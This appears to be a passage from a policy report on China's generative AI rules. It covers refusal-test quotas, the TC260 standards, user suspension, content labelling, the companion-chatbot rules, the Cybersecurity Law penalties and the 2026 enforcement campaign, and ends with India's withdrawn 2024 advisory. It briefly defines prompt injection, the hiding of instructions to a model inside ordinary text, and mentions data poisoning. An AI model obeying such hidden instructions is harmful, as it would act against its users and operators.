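9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) reported that the model would face 2,000 questions designed to elicit censored information and would have to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The article combines two tests. The general bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, which the model may answer, and at least 90 percent of the sampled outputs must be acceptable. The 95 percent refusal rate applies to the must-refuse bank, which needs only 500 questions. The Wall Street Journal wording that 9to5Mac repeats gives the two figures in separate sentences.

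The 5 percent limit has caused a similar confusion. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reported that the CAC had capped refusals at less than 5 percent of questions, so that chatbots could not avoid all political topics. That fairly describes the purpose of the must-answer test, but the cap applies only to that test's question bank. A chatbot that refused fewer than 5 percent of all its test questions would fail the must-refuse test badly.

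Officials may also ask for more than the minimum figures. A Wall Street Journal report of July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the CAC required between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether answers were safe. It also wanted 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Those numbers are at least ten times the minimums, which were already public at the time. If the report is right, a company that prepared only the published minimum could have its filing delayed. However, a larger question bank would not make the results more reliable unless the company also drew larger samples from it.

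### Legal force

The letters GB/T in the standard's number mark it as a recommended national standard. Article 2 of China's Standardization Law (published in English by AppInChina) requires companies to implement mandatory standards but only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, described the draft as advisory and said companies could choose whether to comply.

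Most of the numbers have an even weaker status because they appear in an appendix. The official Chinese text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels both appendices "for reference". The main text contains the 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent qualified rate. It also contains the rule on which questions to refuse, but without a percentage. Appendix B contains the sizes of the banks and samples, the 96 and 98 percent marks for training data, and the 95 and 5 percent marks for refusals.

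A provider therefore doesn't break the law merely because its model refuses only 94 percent of the must-refuse questions. But it still needs a filing number before it can launch, and the standard's introduction lists support for filing, registration and testing among its purposes. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside assessors. Officials can keep a product offline until they are satisfied, so they don't need a mandatory standard to get providers to comply. Companies have no public assurance that the local office will accept results from their own test methods, so most will probably follow Appendix B.

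The rules on training data may have less effect in practice than the test of answers. CSET considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter measures, especially those on personal information and copyrighted works in training data, because China's AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. An official can test a model's answers in an afternoon by asking it questions, but has no similarly easy way to inspect a billion documents.

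### What changed from TC260-003

The percentages appeared before the standard, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003 and dated 29 February 2024. TC260 is the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the committee issued a technical document because companies urgently needed guidance on complying with the Interim Measures. Drafting a full standard would have required an open call for participants. No European company was among the main drafters of TC260-003, although the committee held closed briefings where foreign companies could ask questions.

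Some of the figures are even older. Geopolitechs found in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* that TC260-003 kept the quantities for keyword lists and test questions from an earlier draft. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* dates that draft to October 2023 and the first draft of the national standard to May 2024. Models have become far more capable since 2023, but a provider can still meet the minimum with 2,000 questions.

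Companies that take the test helped to design it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud are among the drafting organisations for both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 standard. Universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped to draft both documents.

The final 2025 standard ranks higher than the technical document, TC260-003, but has softer wording. TC260-003 set all its pass marks in the main text and labelled its list of risks "normative", meaning part of the requirements. Providers were to follow its assessment methods when they filed. Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign any in-house assessment, though one person could sign in two roles. The 2025 standard moved the list and most of the pass marks into reference appendices and dropped the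 signature rule. It also dropped a clause that a recommended standard may not need, which let a provider depart from a requirement if it could prove that another measure was equally safe.

Several changes affect the tests themselves:

- Staff used to check 4,000 items from the training data as a whole. They now check 4,000 of each type.
- Keyword searches and classifiers used to have separate tests of the model's outputs, each with its own 1,000 questions. The new standard combines them into one technical test.
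- The test banks must now explicitly cover every supported language and every type of output.
- The rule on refusals has moved from the section on serving users to the section on model output, which strengthens the argument that the model itself should refuse.

The new standard also leaves providers to decide how many prohibited inputs lead to a user's suspension, where TC260-003 gave numbers.

TC260-003 required companies building on someone else's model to use a foundation model (a general model that others adapt) that had already gone through filing. The May 2024 draft dropped this requirement, and it did not return. Geopolitechs saw this as a clear policy shift, following objections from Chinese companies and experts, that would let providers fine-tune open foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3. Providers would still need a full filing before offering the fine-tuned model to the public.

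The drafters also removed the standard's ban on training with information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Developers would instead have to check whether more than 5 percent of a blocked website's content is illegal or unhealthy, though other laws may still restrict access to it. This is consistent with 9to5Mac's account, in which the government wants Chinese models to benefit from blocked websites and leaves AI companies to censor what the models learn from them.

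## China's duties after launch, including warnings and suspension for users

After launch, a provider must keep checking what its service produces and what its users type. The Interim Measures set out these duties in a few sentences. The 2025 standard adds detail but lets the provider set several important numbers, including how many prohibited prompts lead to a user's suspension.

### Correcting illegal output

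The first paragraph of Article 14 covers the service's own output. In AGORA's English version, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping its generation and transmission and removing it. The provider must also correct the problem, by further training the model or similar means, and report to the authorities.

If a chatbot writes a paragraph praising Hong Kong independence and the user shares the conversation through a public link, a feature DeepSeek offers, the provider must take down the linked page and correct the model.

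The rules require providers to act "promptly" but set no other deadline, since the CAC dropped the draft's three-month limit for retraining. A provider can probably block a phrase the same day and wait until its next round of fine-tuning to change the model.

Article 14 also sets no minimum level of seriousness for reporting. If a service generates 10 million answers a day and one in 10,000 breaks the content rules, a provider that found every violation would, on a literal reading, have to report 1,000 a day. Providers presumably report serious cases and group or omit the rest, but the Interim Measures do not provide for this.

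Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the "producer" of the content. It also requires a service agreement with registered users. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*, took this as a sign that providers may pass some responsibility on to users. DeepSeek's English terms of use (2026), for example, make users responsible for their prompts and the resulting answers, and require users who break the terms to compensate the company for losses, including administrative fines. If DeepSeek is also at fault, the two sides share the liability. These terms may help DeepSeek recover money, but they do not release it from its duties under Article 9.

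### Monitoring, complaints and new assessments

Article 14 applies only to what a provider discovers, so on its own it would give providers a reason not to monitor their services. The 2025 standard therefore requires providers to monitor and evaluate the running service regularly. They must also prepare emergency measures and deal promptly with any safety problems they find, including through targeted fine-tuning.

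The standard requires checks on users' input to stop attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside ordinary text. The checks must also detect illegal or "unhealthy" requests, using keywords, classifiers or other means.

The reference appendix in CSET's translation recommends a keyword library of at least 10,000 terms, updated at least once a week, so a new nickname for a leader could be added within days. The library should contain at least 200 terms for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider chooses the subjects of the other 7,500.

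The number of monitoring staff must suit the scale of the service, but the standard gives no ratio. The staff's duties include following national policy and analysing complaints. Under the appendix's methods, an assessor compares staff numbers with the size of the service and interviews staff about their work. The assessor also looks for records showing that monitoring has improved output, and a provider without them would fail this check whatever the size of its team.

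Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires providers to offer users an easy way to complain and to publish their complaint procedure and time limits for a response. Users can also complain to the authorities under Article 18. The standard allows providers to take complaints by telephone, email, chat window or text message, and to set their own time limit. The assessor checks whether the provider kept to that limit, so a company that promises a reply within 60 days complies if it replies in 50.

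After an "important" update to the model, a term the standard does not define, the provider must repeat its in-house safety assessment. The output tests alone require sampling at least 2,600 questions, and staff must judge at least 1,600 of the answers themselves. A provider that fine-tunes its model every week to correct faults therefore has a strong incentive to classify most updates as minor. The standard does not require the provider to wait for official approval before releasing the new version, although Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to formalities for changing an algorithm filing.

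### From a prohibited prompt to suspension

The second paragraph of Article 14 covers users who engage in illegal activities. It does not require the provider to apply the sanctions in order, from a warning to ending the service.

The 2025 standard requires providers to announce that they will take measures such as suspension against users who enter illegal or unhealthy content a certain number of times in a row or in one day. Providers set both numbers themselves, whereas the earlier TC260-003 fixed them at three in a row or five in a day.

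Suppose Lin, an invented student in Chengdu, uses a chatbot whose provider has kept the old numbers.

| What happens | What the rules prescribe | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lin asks for slogans demanding Hong Kong's independence | A check on the input, and a refusal | The wording of the refusal, and whether to add a warning |
| Lin tries again, replacing "independence" with a similar-sounding word | The same check and refusal | How hard the filter looks for disguised words |
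| Lin asks whether the 2019 protests were a democracy movement or a riot, and the filter flags the question | An answer, because the question is not obviously extreme | Whether the false alarm counts, and whether a person reviews it |
| The system counts three prohibited inputs in a row and suspends Lin | Suspension or a similar measure, under an announced rule | The limit, the length of the suspension, and whether to restrict functions first |
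| Lin complains | A complaint channel and a time limit for handling complaints | The time limit, who reviews the case, and what Lin learns about the reasons |

The standard does not require the provider to exclude false alarms, such as the third input, from the count, or to have a person check before suspending a user.

The provider must also decide whether to report Lin. Article 14 requires it to keep a record and file a report when a user engages in illegal activities. The suspension rule also covers "unhealthy" information, so a provider could suspend Lin without concluding that Lin had done anything illegal. A cautious company might report Lin anyway, but Article 11 prohibits providers from illegally keeping or passing on input that identifies a user. Unless Lin's prompts amount to illegal activity, the provider needs another legal basis for passing them on.

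The daily limit of five flagged prompts has a large effect on people who often write about politics. Suppose a user sends 50 permitted prompts a day and the filter wrongly flags each one with an independent probability of 4 percent, which is close to the error rates in published tests of classifiers. The chance of at least five false alarms in a day is then about 5 percent. Chu and colleagues found that most of the harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard's strict mode flagged touched on politics, so the error rate for a history student may be much higher. At 10 percent, the chance of reaching the limit through false alarms rises to 57 percent. Raising the limit to ten would cut that chance to about 2 percent.

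### Notice and appeal

Article 14 requires providers to act against users "in accordance with laws and agreements", so how a user is treated depends partly on the company's terms. DeepSeek's English terms of March 2026 allow it to issue warnings, set deadlines for correction, restrict functions, suspend or close accounts, and ban users from registering again. DeepSeek decides "independently" which of these to apply. The terms do not specify how many violations lead to suspension, although the standard requires providers to announce a rule based on the number of violations.

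They also list no way to appeal these measures. DeepSeek promises users a chance to explain or object only when it restricts them over doubtful registration details. Other users can send an email or press a contact button, but the button appears only after they log in, which a suspended user may be unable to do. They can also sue in a court with jurisdiction over DeepSeek's registered office in Hangzhou.

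An older DeepSeek user agreement, from the product's alpha test, was more explicit about politics. It barred users from entering content that would lead the model to produce output opposing the constitution's fundamental principles, insulting martyrs or inciting unlawful demonstrations. It also prohibited getting around the filter with altered or similar-sounding words, as Lin did. The company could respond to violations "without notice", with measures up to an account ban.

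DeepSeek's 2026 English terms contain neither that phrase nor the list of political subjects. They prohibit hateful, violent and sexual content, among other things, and any use that violates laws or "regulatory policies". Someone who read only these terms would not learn that they could lose their account for requesting independence slogans. The Chinese terms may be more specific.

Under the *Account Suspension and Appeals* page for its chatbot Kimi, Moonshot may block content, freeze or close an account, and revoke services the user has paid for. Users can appeal by email, and Moonshot promises to reply "as soon as possible". If an appeal counts as a complaint under Article 15, that promise is probably too vague, because the article requires providers to publish time limits.

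An English-language AI usage policy from Alibaba lists warnings, content removal, account restrictions and legal action, and says the company uses human reviewers as well as automated systems. The Chinese usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen, in effect since 13 December 2025, includes sample prompts that could cause legal trouble, such as a request for an illustration of a particular company's character. Such examples give users clearer notice than a list of legal categories. For political prompts, however, they would also show users which wordings to avoid, so a provider may prefer to keep them private.

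The Interim Measures do not require notice before a suspension, a statement of reasons or an independent review. A user can complain to the authorities under Article 18 if a service breaks the rules, but a mistaken suspension may not break any. The best argument for a user suspended by mistake may be Article 13, which requires providers to keep the service stable so that users can use it normally.

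### Labels for tracing content

Once a user posts generated content elsewhere, the provider can no longer remove it, but labels can still help the authorities trace its source. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires providers to label generated images and video under the deep synthesis rules, which have been in force since 10 January 2023.

More detailed labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels that tell people content is AI-generated, and hidden labels in the file's metadata (information stored with the file). The hidden labels record the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. SESEC identifies the accompanying technical standard as GB 45438-2025, which is mandatory, unlike the 2025 standard on model safety.

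If Lin posts a generated picture of the 2019 protests, an investigator can read the provider's code in the file's metadata and ask the provider which account made it. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) that the deep synthesis rules also require providers to verify users' real identities, so the account can lead to a person. The method works poorly for text because copying a paragraph doesn't copy the file's metadata. A screenshot of a picture also loses the original metadata. DeepSeek's terms prohibit users from deleting or hiding labels, but the company can do little about screenshots it doesn't see.

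### Companion services

China now has separate rules for chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July, as Chen (2026) reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. The rules supplement the Interim Measures, so a companion service must comply with both.

A draft from December 2025 left unclear whether the rules would cover only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots, a question that a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) called critical. The final text, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), applies to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if they involve no such interaction.

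It is unclear, for example, whether the definitions cover a general chatbot that its provider sells as a work assistant but that many people confide in every evening. In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Sun Yat-sen University*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the definitions need improvement and that the rules do not make clear enough who bears the duties. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

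Most of the new duties concern dependence and mental health. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The rules also restrict political content. Article 8 repeats most of the prohibitions in the Interim Measures and adds a ban on "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that reject its own. An app with a fictional grandfather who talks about the Cultural Revolution therefore has to control what the character says about it, as well as monitor the user's mood.

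Press and legal summaries often mention a safety assessment at one million registered users, but that is only one of the triggers. A provider must assess the service and send a report to the CAC's provincial office in any of these cases:

- It launches a companion service or adds companion functions to an existing one. Latham & Watkins read this as requiring the assessment before launch.
- New technology changes the service significantly.
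- The service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service has safety risks that may affect national security or the public interest.
- The CAC or another authority specifies a further case, or the CAC's national or provincial office tells the provider to carry out an assessment.

Even the smallest companion app therefore needs an assessment when it launches. It needs another if it grows past either user threshold, and an app with few registered users can reach the monthly-user threshold first. The rules set no deadline for reporting after a service crosses either threshold.

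The assessment covers training data, safety measures, the handling of users in crisis, protection of minors and older people, complaints, and the correction of major risks found earlier. It includes no numerical test of political answers, but the tests in the 2025 standard still apply to companion services that need a filing. Provincial offices review the reports every year and can inspect a provider on site. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and refuse, suspend or remove any that breaks the rules.

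Users of companion apps also have a clearer way to challenge a suspension. Article 21 requires providers to offer a channel for users' appeals, separate from public complaints, and to state a time limit for replying. If Lin's chatbot had been a companion app, its provider would have had to accept the appeal and report the outcome within that limit, but it would still have set the limit and decided the case itself.

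## China's sanctions against providers, from warning to closure

A provider that skips filing or neglects its duties after launch can face penalties from a warning to the loss of its business licence. The Interim Measures provide for only the milder penalties. The large fines and the power to close a company come from the Cybersecurity Law, whose amendments took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Article 21 and the missing fine

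Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, the regulator first applies existing legislation. AGORA's English version names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, and allows for others. The regulator can impose the article's own penalties only where those laws specify none. These penalties are a warning, public criticism (an official notice naming the offender), an order to correct the violation and, at most, suspension of the service. Police and courts deal with conduct that breaches public-order rules or the criminal law.

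The final version dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but regulators could still fine providers under the other laws. Since January 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan.

Whether a provider risks a fine therefore depends on which duty it has broken. The Cybersecurity Law has penalties for leaving prohibited content online, failing to check users' identities and poor network security, among other things, but none of its penalty articles mentions the filing of AI services. On a plain reading, a provider that has only failed to file faces the sanctions listed in Article 21 itself, which do not include a fine, although the separate rules on algorithm filing may add one.

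### Fines for failing to stop prohibited information

Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one. An operator that discovers prohibited information in what its users publish must stop transmitting it at once, remove it, keep it from spreading, save the records and report to the authorities. Under Article 52, the operator must also act when officials find such information and order it to stop transmission. Article 69 sets the penalties for failing in either duty, shown here from CSET's translation of the amended law.

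| Trigger | Penalty for the company | Fine for responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to stop, remove, record or report prohibited information | Order to correct, warning and public criticism, with an optional fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Fine of 500,000 to 2 million yuan. The regulator may also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke licences | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
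| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | Fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan. The regulator must also order suspension, closure or revocation | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

The law now lets the regulator add a fine to a first warning, even if the provider corrects the fault immediately, but does not require it to. The previous version reserved fines for serious cases and for providers that refused to correct a fault. The law firm Fangda Partners describes a similar change in the article on network security, where a first failure that caused no harm used to bring only a warning and can now bring a fine of up to 50,000 yuan.

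The maximum fine for content violations has risen from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (about $1.41 million), according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025). An optional fine in the lowest tier can now be as large as the old maximum.

The boundaries between the tiers are vague. Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) notes that Article 69 does not define or give examples of "serious" circumstances or exceptionally severe consequences. The firm expects that only operators of critical information infrastructure will face fines near 10 million yuan. It infers this from the law's example of such infrastructure losing its main functions. But that example is in the article on network security, and the article on content has no equivalent, so chatbot companies might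 also face top-tier fines.

It is also uncertain how well Article 69 fits a chatbot. Article 49 concerns information that users publish, whereas the provider's own system generates a chatbot's answer, and often only one person sees it. A provider could argue that the duty begins when a user shares the answer through a public link. Article 9 of the Interim Measures weakens that argument by making the provider responsible as the content's producer. However, a different provision of the Cybersecurity Law, Article 71, covers those who publish prohibited information themselves, and it refers to other laws and sets no fine. Local regulators have nonetheless used the Cybersecurity Law against an AI chat function.

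Article 69 applies the same fines to app stores. A store that knows an app contains prohibited information must stop serving the developer, remove the material, keep records and report. The risk of a fine gives stores a reason to remove a doubtful chatbot quickly, whatever the regulator has decided about its provider.

For a company the size of Alibaba, even a fine of 10 million yuan is small, and weeks offline would cost far more. A start-up may find the fine as threatening as closure, and its managers can face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan. Article 70 also provides for recording violations in credit records and making them public.

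### Five levels of penalty

Within each tier, the regulator must still choose the amount of the penalty. On 26 June 2025 the CAC issued rules for how its offices choose it, effective 1 August. The rules cover internet enforcement in general and set five levels. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) lists these as no penalty, reduced, mitigating, ordinary and aggravated. In Chinese administrative law, a "reduced" penalty is below the statutory minimum, while a "mitigating" one is within the statutory range but near the bottom.

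Officials consider the nature and consequences of the violation, whether the company was at fault, and the effect on society, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted regulations* (2025). Cooperation and minor first offences lower the level of punishment, and repeat offences raise it. Serious harm to the security of online content and serious violations of the rules protecting minors are also grounds for heavier punishment, according to Qi's *New Rules Taking Effect in August* (2025).

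The first of those grounds matters most for sensitive topics. If officials believe a chatbot's answers seriously harmed content security, they can treat the circumstances as "serious" and move the case to the second tier. They might then use the same finding to choose a fine near the top of that tier. Neither summary of the CAC's rules mentions a safeguard against counting one finding twice.

Under the rules, officials must calculate fines in proportion within the statutory range, and local offices may refine the method. Suppose an office divided the lowest range in Article 69 into three equal parts. A mitigated fine would then be 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, an ordinary one 200,000 to 350,000, and an aggravated one 350,000 to 500,000. Another office could divide the range differently, as long as it followed the framework of the office above it. Providers with similar faults may therefore pay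 different amounts in different provinces.

The amended Cybersecurity Law confirms that the leniency rules in China's Administrative Penalty Law apply. Latham & Watkins lists several grounds for a smaller fine, including reducing the harm, helping investigators and confessing to violations the authorities did not know about. Officials may waive a penalty if the violation was minor and harmless and the company corrected it promptly. They generally lose the power to punish after two years.

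These rules give providers a reason to report their own mistakes, as Article 14 of the Interim Measures already requires. A company that finds a prohibited answer, blocks it, retrains the model and tells the CAC has a good case for leniency. But each report also creates a record, and a company that files many may look like a repeat offender. Providers have to weigh this risk without knowing how their local CAC office counts such reports.

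A provider has more procedural rights against the CAC than a suspended user has against the provider. Officials must explain the reasons for a penalty and the standard they applied. China Justice Observer's *China issues procedural rules for cyber law enforcement* explains that, under the CAC's rules, the provider can present a defence and ask for a hearing before the decision. Afterwards it can sue or apply for administrative reconsideration, which is a review within the government.

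### An unfiled chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Chongqing downloads an open model, runs it on its own servers and opens a chatbot to the public without filing.

The local CAC office might start by interviewing Heron's manager. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law allows such interviews when a network poses relatively large security risks, and officials use them far more often than formal penalties. In Changsha, the capital of Hunan, internet regulators held 259 enforcement interviews in 2025 and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. Those figures cover all internet enforcement, so they don't show how often regulators interviewed AI companies.

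If the office acts formally, it can warn Heron and order it to correct the fault. This is nominally one of the mildest measures available, but for an unfiled service an order to correct has much the same effect as a suspension. Heron cannot get a filing number in a few days, because provincial and national officials must first review and test the service, so it can comply quickly only by taking the chatbot offline.

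Suppose Heron stays online. The office can now order suspension under Article 21, but it still cannot impose a fine under that article. The office then finds that the chatbot has written slogans for Hong Kong's independence on a public page of Heron's site. Heron's staff knew about the page and left it up, so Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law also applies. If Heron deletes the page the same day, it faces a warning and public criticism, and perhaps a fine of at least 50,000 yuan. As a first offender that corrected the fault promptly, it can ask for leniency.

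If Heron refuses to delete the page, its fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, the manager must pay at least 50,000 yuan, and officials may close the site. If millions of people then share the slogans and officials judge the impact exceptionally severe, the company's fine is at least 2 million yuan, and the regulator must also suspend or close the business or revoke its licences.

If the office considers the case serious, both Article 21 and Article 69 allow it to impose the second-stage penalties immediately. The law does not specify what happens if the page only describes the 2019 protests as a democracy movement. Officials would have to decide whether that description is prohibited information before they could use Article 69.

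### What local regulators have done

Most of the published cases have ended in lighter sanctions. In December 2025 the internet regulator in Chongqing announced a decision from the city's Rongchang district that closely matches the duties in the Interim Measures. The operator of an AI platform had not set up the required systems for cybersecurity and content moderation, and its chat function had produced prohibited material. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that regulators ordered the operator to fix the problems by a deadline and formally warned the staff responsible.

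MLex's summary mentions no fine, which is consistent with the old law. That law was still in force and allowed a fine at that stage only in serious cases. Regulators could now fine an operator for the same conduct, so the case is a poor guide to future penalties for a first offence.

Regulators in Chongqing had also acted in mid-2024. A technology studio in Nanchuan district with more than ten websites was offering access to ChatGPT without a safety assessment. The local branch of the CAC summoned the studio's representatives and told them to disable the access immediately, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. As with Heron, the service went offline because of the order to correct.

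In the same round, the regulator also penalised an AI writing platform, a gaming site and a legal services site for failing to block illegal information that generative AI services produced. Tech Edition lists fines, business shutdowns and detention of those responsible as possible punishments, but does not say which penalty each site received. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* also counts four providers, probably the same ones, in a half-yearly enforcement update and names the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law as the legal basis.

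Neither account identifies the illegal information. The writing platform and the Rongchang chat function may each have produced criticism of the Party, pornography or instructions for fraud. These cases show that regulators punish providers for a model's output, but not whether they have punished anyone for a political answer.

Regulators have been readier to impose fines in related fields. *The Newly Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect This Month* (Jin, 2026) describes a Beijing company whose app let users upload AI avatars and collected data on which other apps they installed and removed. The authorities issued a correction order, a warning and a fine in a single decision. *Fake DeepSeek and ChatGPT services draw penalties in China* (Digital Watch) reports that China's market regulator has fined companies that passed off their own services as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The first case concerned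 privacy and the others unfair competition, so they show little about how the CAC sets fines for content.

Individuals can also face penalties, even before a case reaches the second tier of Article 69. Staff in Rongchang received a warning, and China Daily (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CAC announced penalties over the labelling of AI-generated content, including penalties for the individuals responsible.

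In the most severe case, the founder of the AI service Alien Chat is reportedly under criminal prosecution over pornographic content that the AI generated. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, mention the case in *China Trends and Developments* while warning that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content. They do not say whether regulators had warned the company first.

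Criminal liability is separate from the administrative tiers, so prosecutors need not wait for a provider to ignore a warning and pay a fine. The Alien Chat case shows that prosecutors may hold a person responsible for text that a model wrote in reply to somebody else. But the case concerns pornography, which Chinese law treats as a crime in its own right, so it does not imply that a founder faces prison whenever a model gives a forbidden answer about history.

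### The 2026 campaign

Local decisions cover a few providers at a time, but in April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against AI services that break the rules, as part of its yearly "Qinglang" (clear and bright) clean-up of the internet. The first phase's targets included failure to register large models as required, weak safety reviews, inadequate content filters, missing or faulty labels, and data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material for AI systems to learn from.

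The CAC announced the results of that phase on 6 July, as Wang Xuemei (2026) reported in *China's Internet Regulator Takes Stock of Its AI Campaign*. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gave further figures on 2 September. These later figures appear to cover only the second phase, because they are smaller in two categories and the targets Xinhua lists match those the CAC had announced for that phase.

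| | First phase, reported 6 July | Next phase, reported 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| AI products | Over 14,000 removed, including websites, apps and agents | Over 2,400 websites and apps "dealt with" |
| Accounts | Over 26,000 blocked | Action against over 49,000 |
| Items of content removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Other removals | Over 1,300 product listings and nine open datasets | None reported |

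The drop from 14,000 to 2,400 may reflect differences in what was counted and targeted rather than slower enforcement. The first figure includes AI agents, thousands of which can be hosted on one platform, while the second counts only websites and apps. "Dealt with" in the second figure may also include warnings as well as removals. The second phase had different targets, namely false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors.

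By early July the campaign had removed nearly nine times as many products as the authorities had filed or registered nationwide by the end of June. The removals include agents and products with other faults, so the total is not a count of unfiled chatbots. But it suggests that a large part of the market had developed without going through the clearance procedure, or at least without following the rules that apply after clearance.

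The nine datasets taken offline are a small but unusual part of the totals. A developer that publishes a dataset but offers no chatbot to the public may fall outside the Interim Measures. By removing the datasets, the authorities acted on material that other companies use for training, without waiting to test their models' outputs.

Large companies appear in these announcements mainly as helpers. Huawei's app store began checking registration and labelling, and Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known prohibited files. The CAC said that by September, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and outputs. Both articles are from state media and rely on the regulator's account. Neither reports how much the changes improved accuracy or how many lawful requests the stricter filters block.

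### Whether removal follows a warning

The legal texts suggest that a provider first gets a chance to correct its fault, but the campaign figures are hard to reconcile with that. Even if the first phase began on 1 April, the authorities and platforms removed more than 140 products a day until the results came out. The Changsha regulators, by contrast, penalised 15 companies in a year. Officials probably did not open a case, hear a defence and issue a decision for each of the 14,000 products.

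Platforms and app stores probably carried out many of the removals. Wang Xuemei describes a system in Beijing that combined platforms' own checks with regular monitoring, technical screening and case reviews, and led to the quick removal of products and accounts. In September, Xinhua reported that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were rechecking apps they already carried. Xie and Zhao describe the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, which was also a decision that a store made and announced itself.

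Users lose access whether the CAC or an app store removes a product, but the developer's options for challenging the removal differ. When the CAC imposes a formal penalty, it gives reasons, and the developer has a right to be heard and to sue. When a store removes an app under its own terms, the developer may only be able to complain to the store, and the CAC may never have issued a decision for a court to review.

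Some of these products may have received warnings before they disappeared, but the announcements don't include this information. They also give no figures for interviews, warnings, orders to correct or fines, so it is impossible to calculate how many providers corrected their faults in time and stayed online.

The totals are even less informative about political content, because neither phase's results divide the millions of deleted items by subject. The first phase targeted weak content filters, which have to cover politics but also pornography and fraud. The second phase's list of targets does not mention political content, although "false information" could include claims about the government or history. The examples the CAC published in September were accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures, and platforms whose AI agents had sexual or otherwise harmful profiles and dialogue.

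The lack of published political cases has several possible explanations. Providers may block so much before and after launch that few forbidden answers reach the public. When one does, regulators may settle the matter in a private interview. They may also avoid publicising such cases because a notice explaining the offence would have to describe what the chatbot had written about the Party or its leaders.

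## India's withdrawn permission rule and its removal deadlines

In March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told companies to get government permission before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users, a demand similar to China's requirement for clearance before launch. MeitY dropped the demand two weeks later. Its current rules, amended in February 2026, rely on labels, technical controls and a three-hour deadline for removing content after an official order.

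### The advisory of March 2024

In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A national election was approaching, and the ministry reacted strongly. The Indian law firm JSA (*MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, 2024) and the Internet Governance Project (*Unpacking India's New AI Advisory*, 2024) both link the ministry's 1 March advisory to this dispute.

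MeitY addressed the advisory to platforms and "intermediaries", the Indian legal term for services that handle information for other people. LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India* quotes the main clause, which allowed companies to offer "under-testing / unreliable" models only with the government's "explicit permission". The clause does not explain how to tell whether a model is reliable, so an Indian start-up could not work out from it whether it needed permission. A company preparing for China's tests, by contrast, can count its model's refusals.

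The advisory also told companies to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process, and to label synthetic text as well as media, as Sinha (2024) reported in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. Companies were to use a consent pop-up to warn users that answers might be wrong.

It was doubtful whether companies had to obey the advisory. IAPP's *India's Foray into Regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding under Indian law. But MeitY presented this one as guidance on companies' existing duties under the Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules), which are binding, so a cautious company could not safely ignore it.

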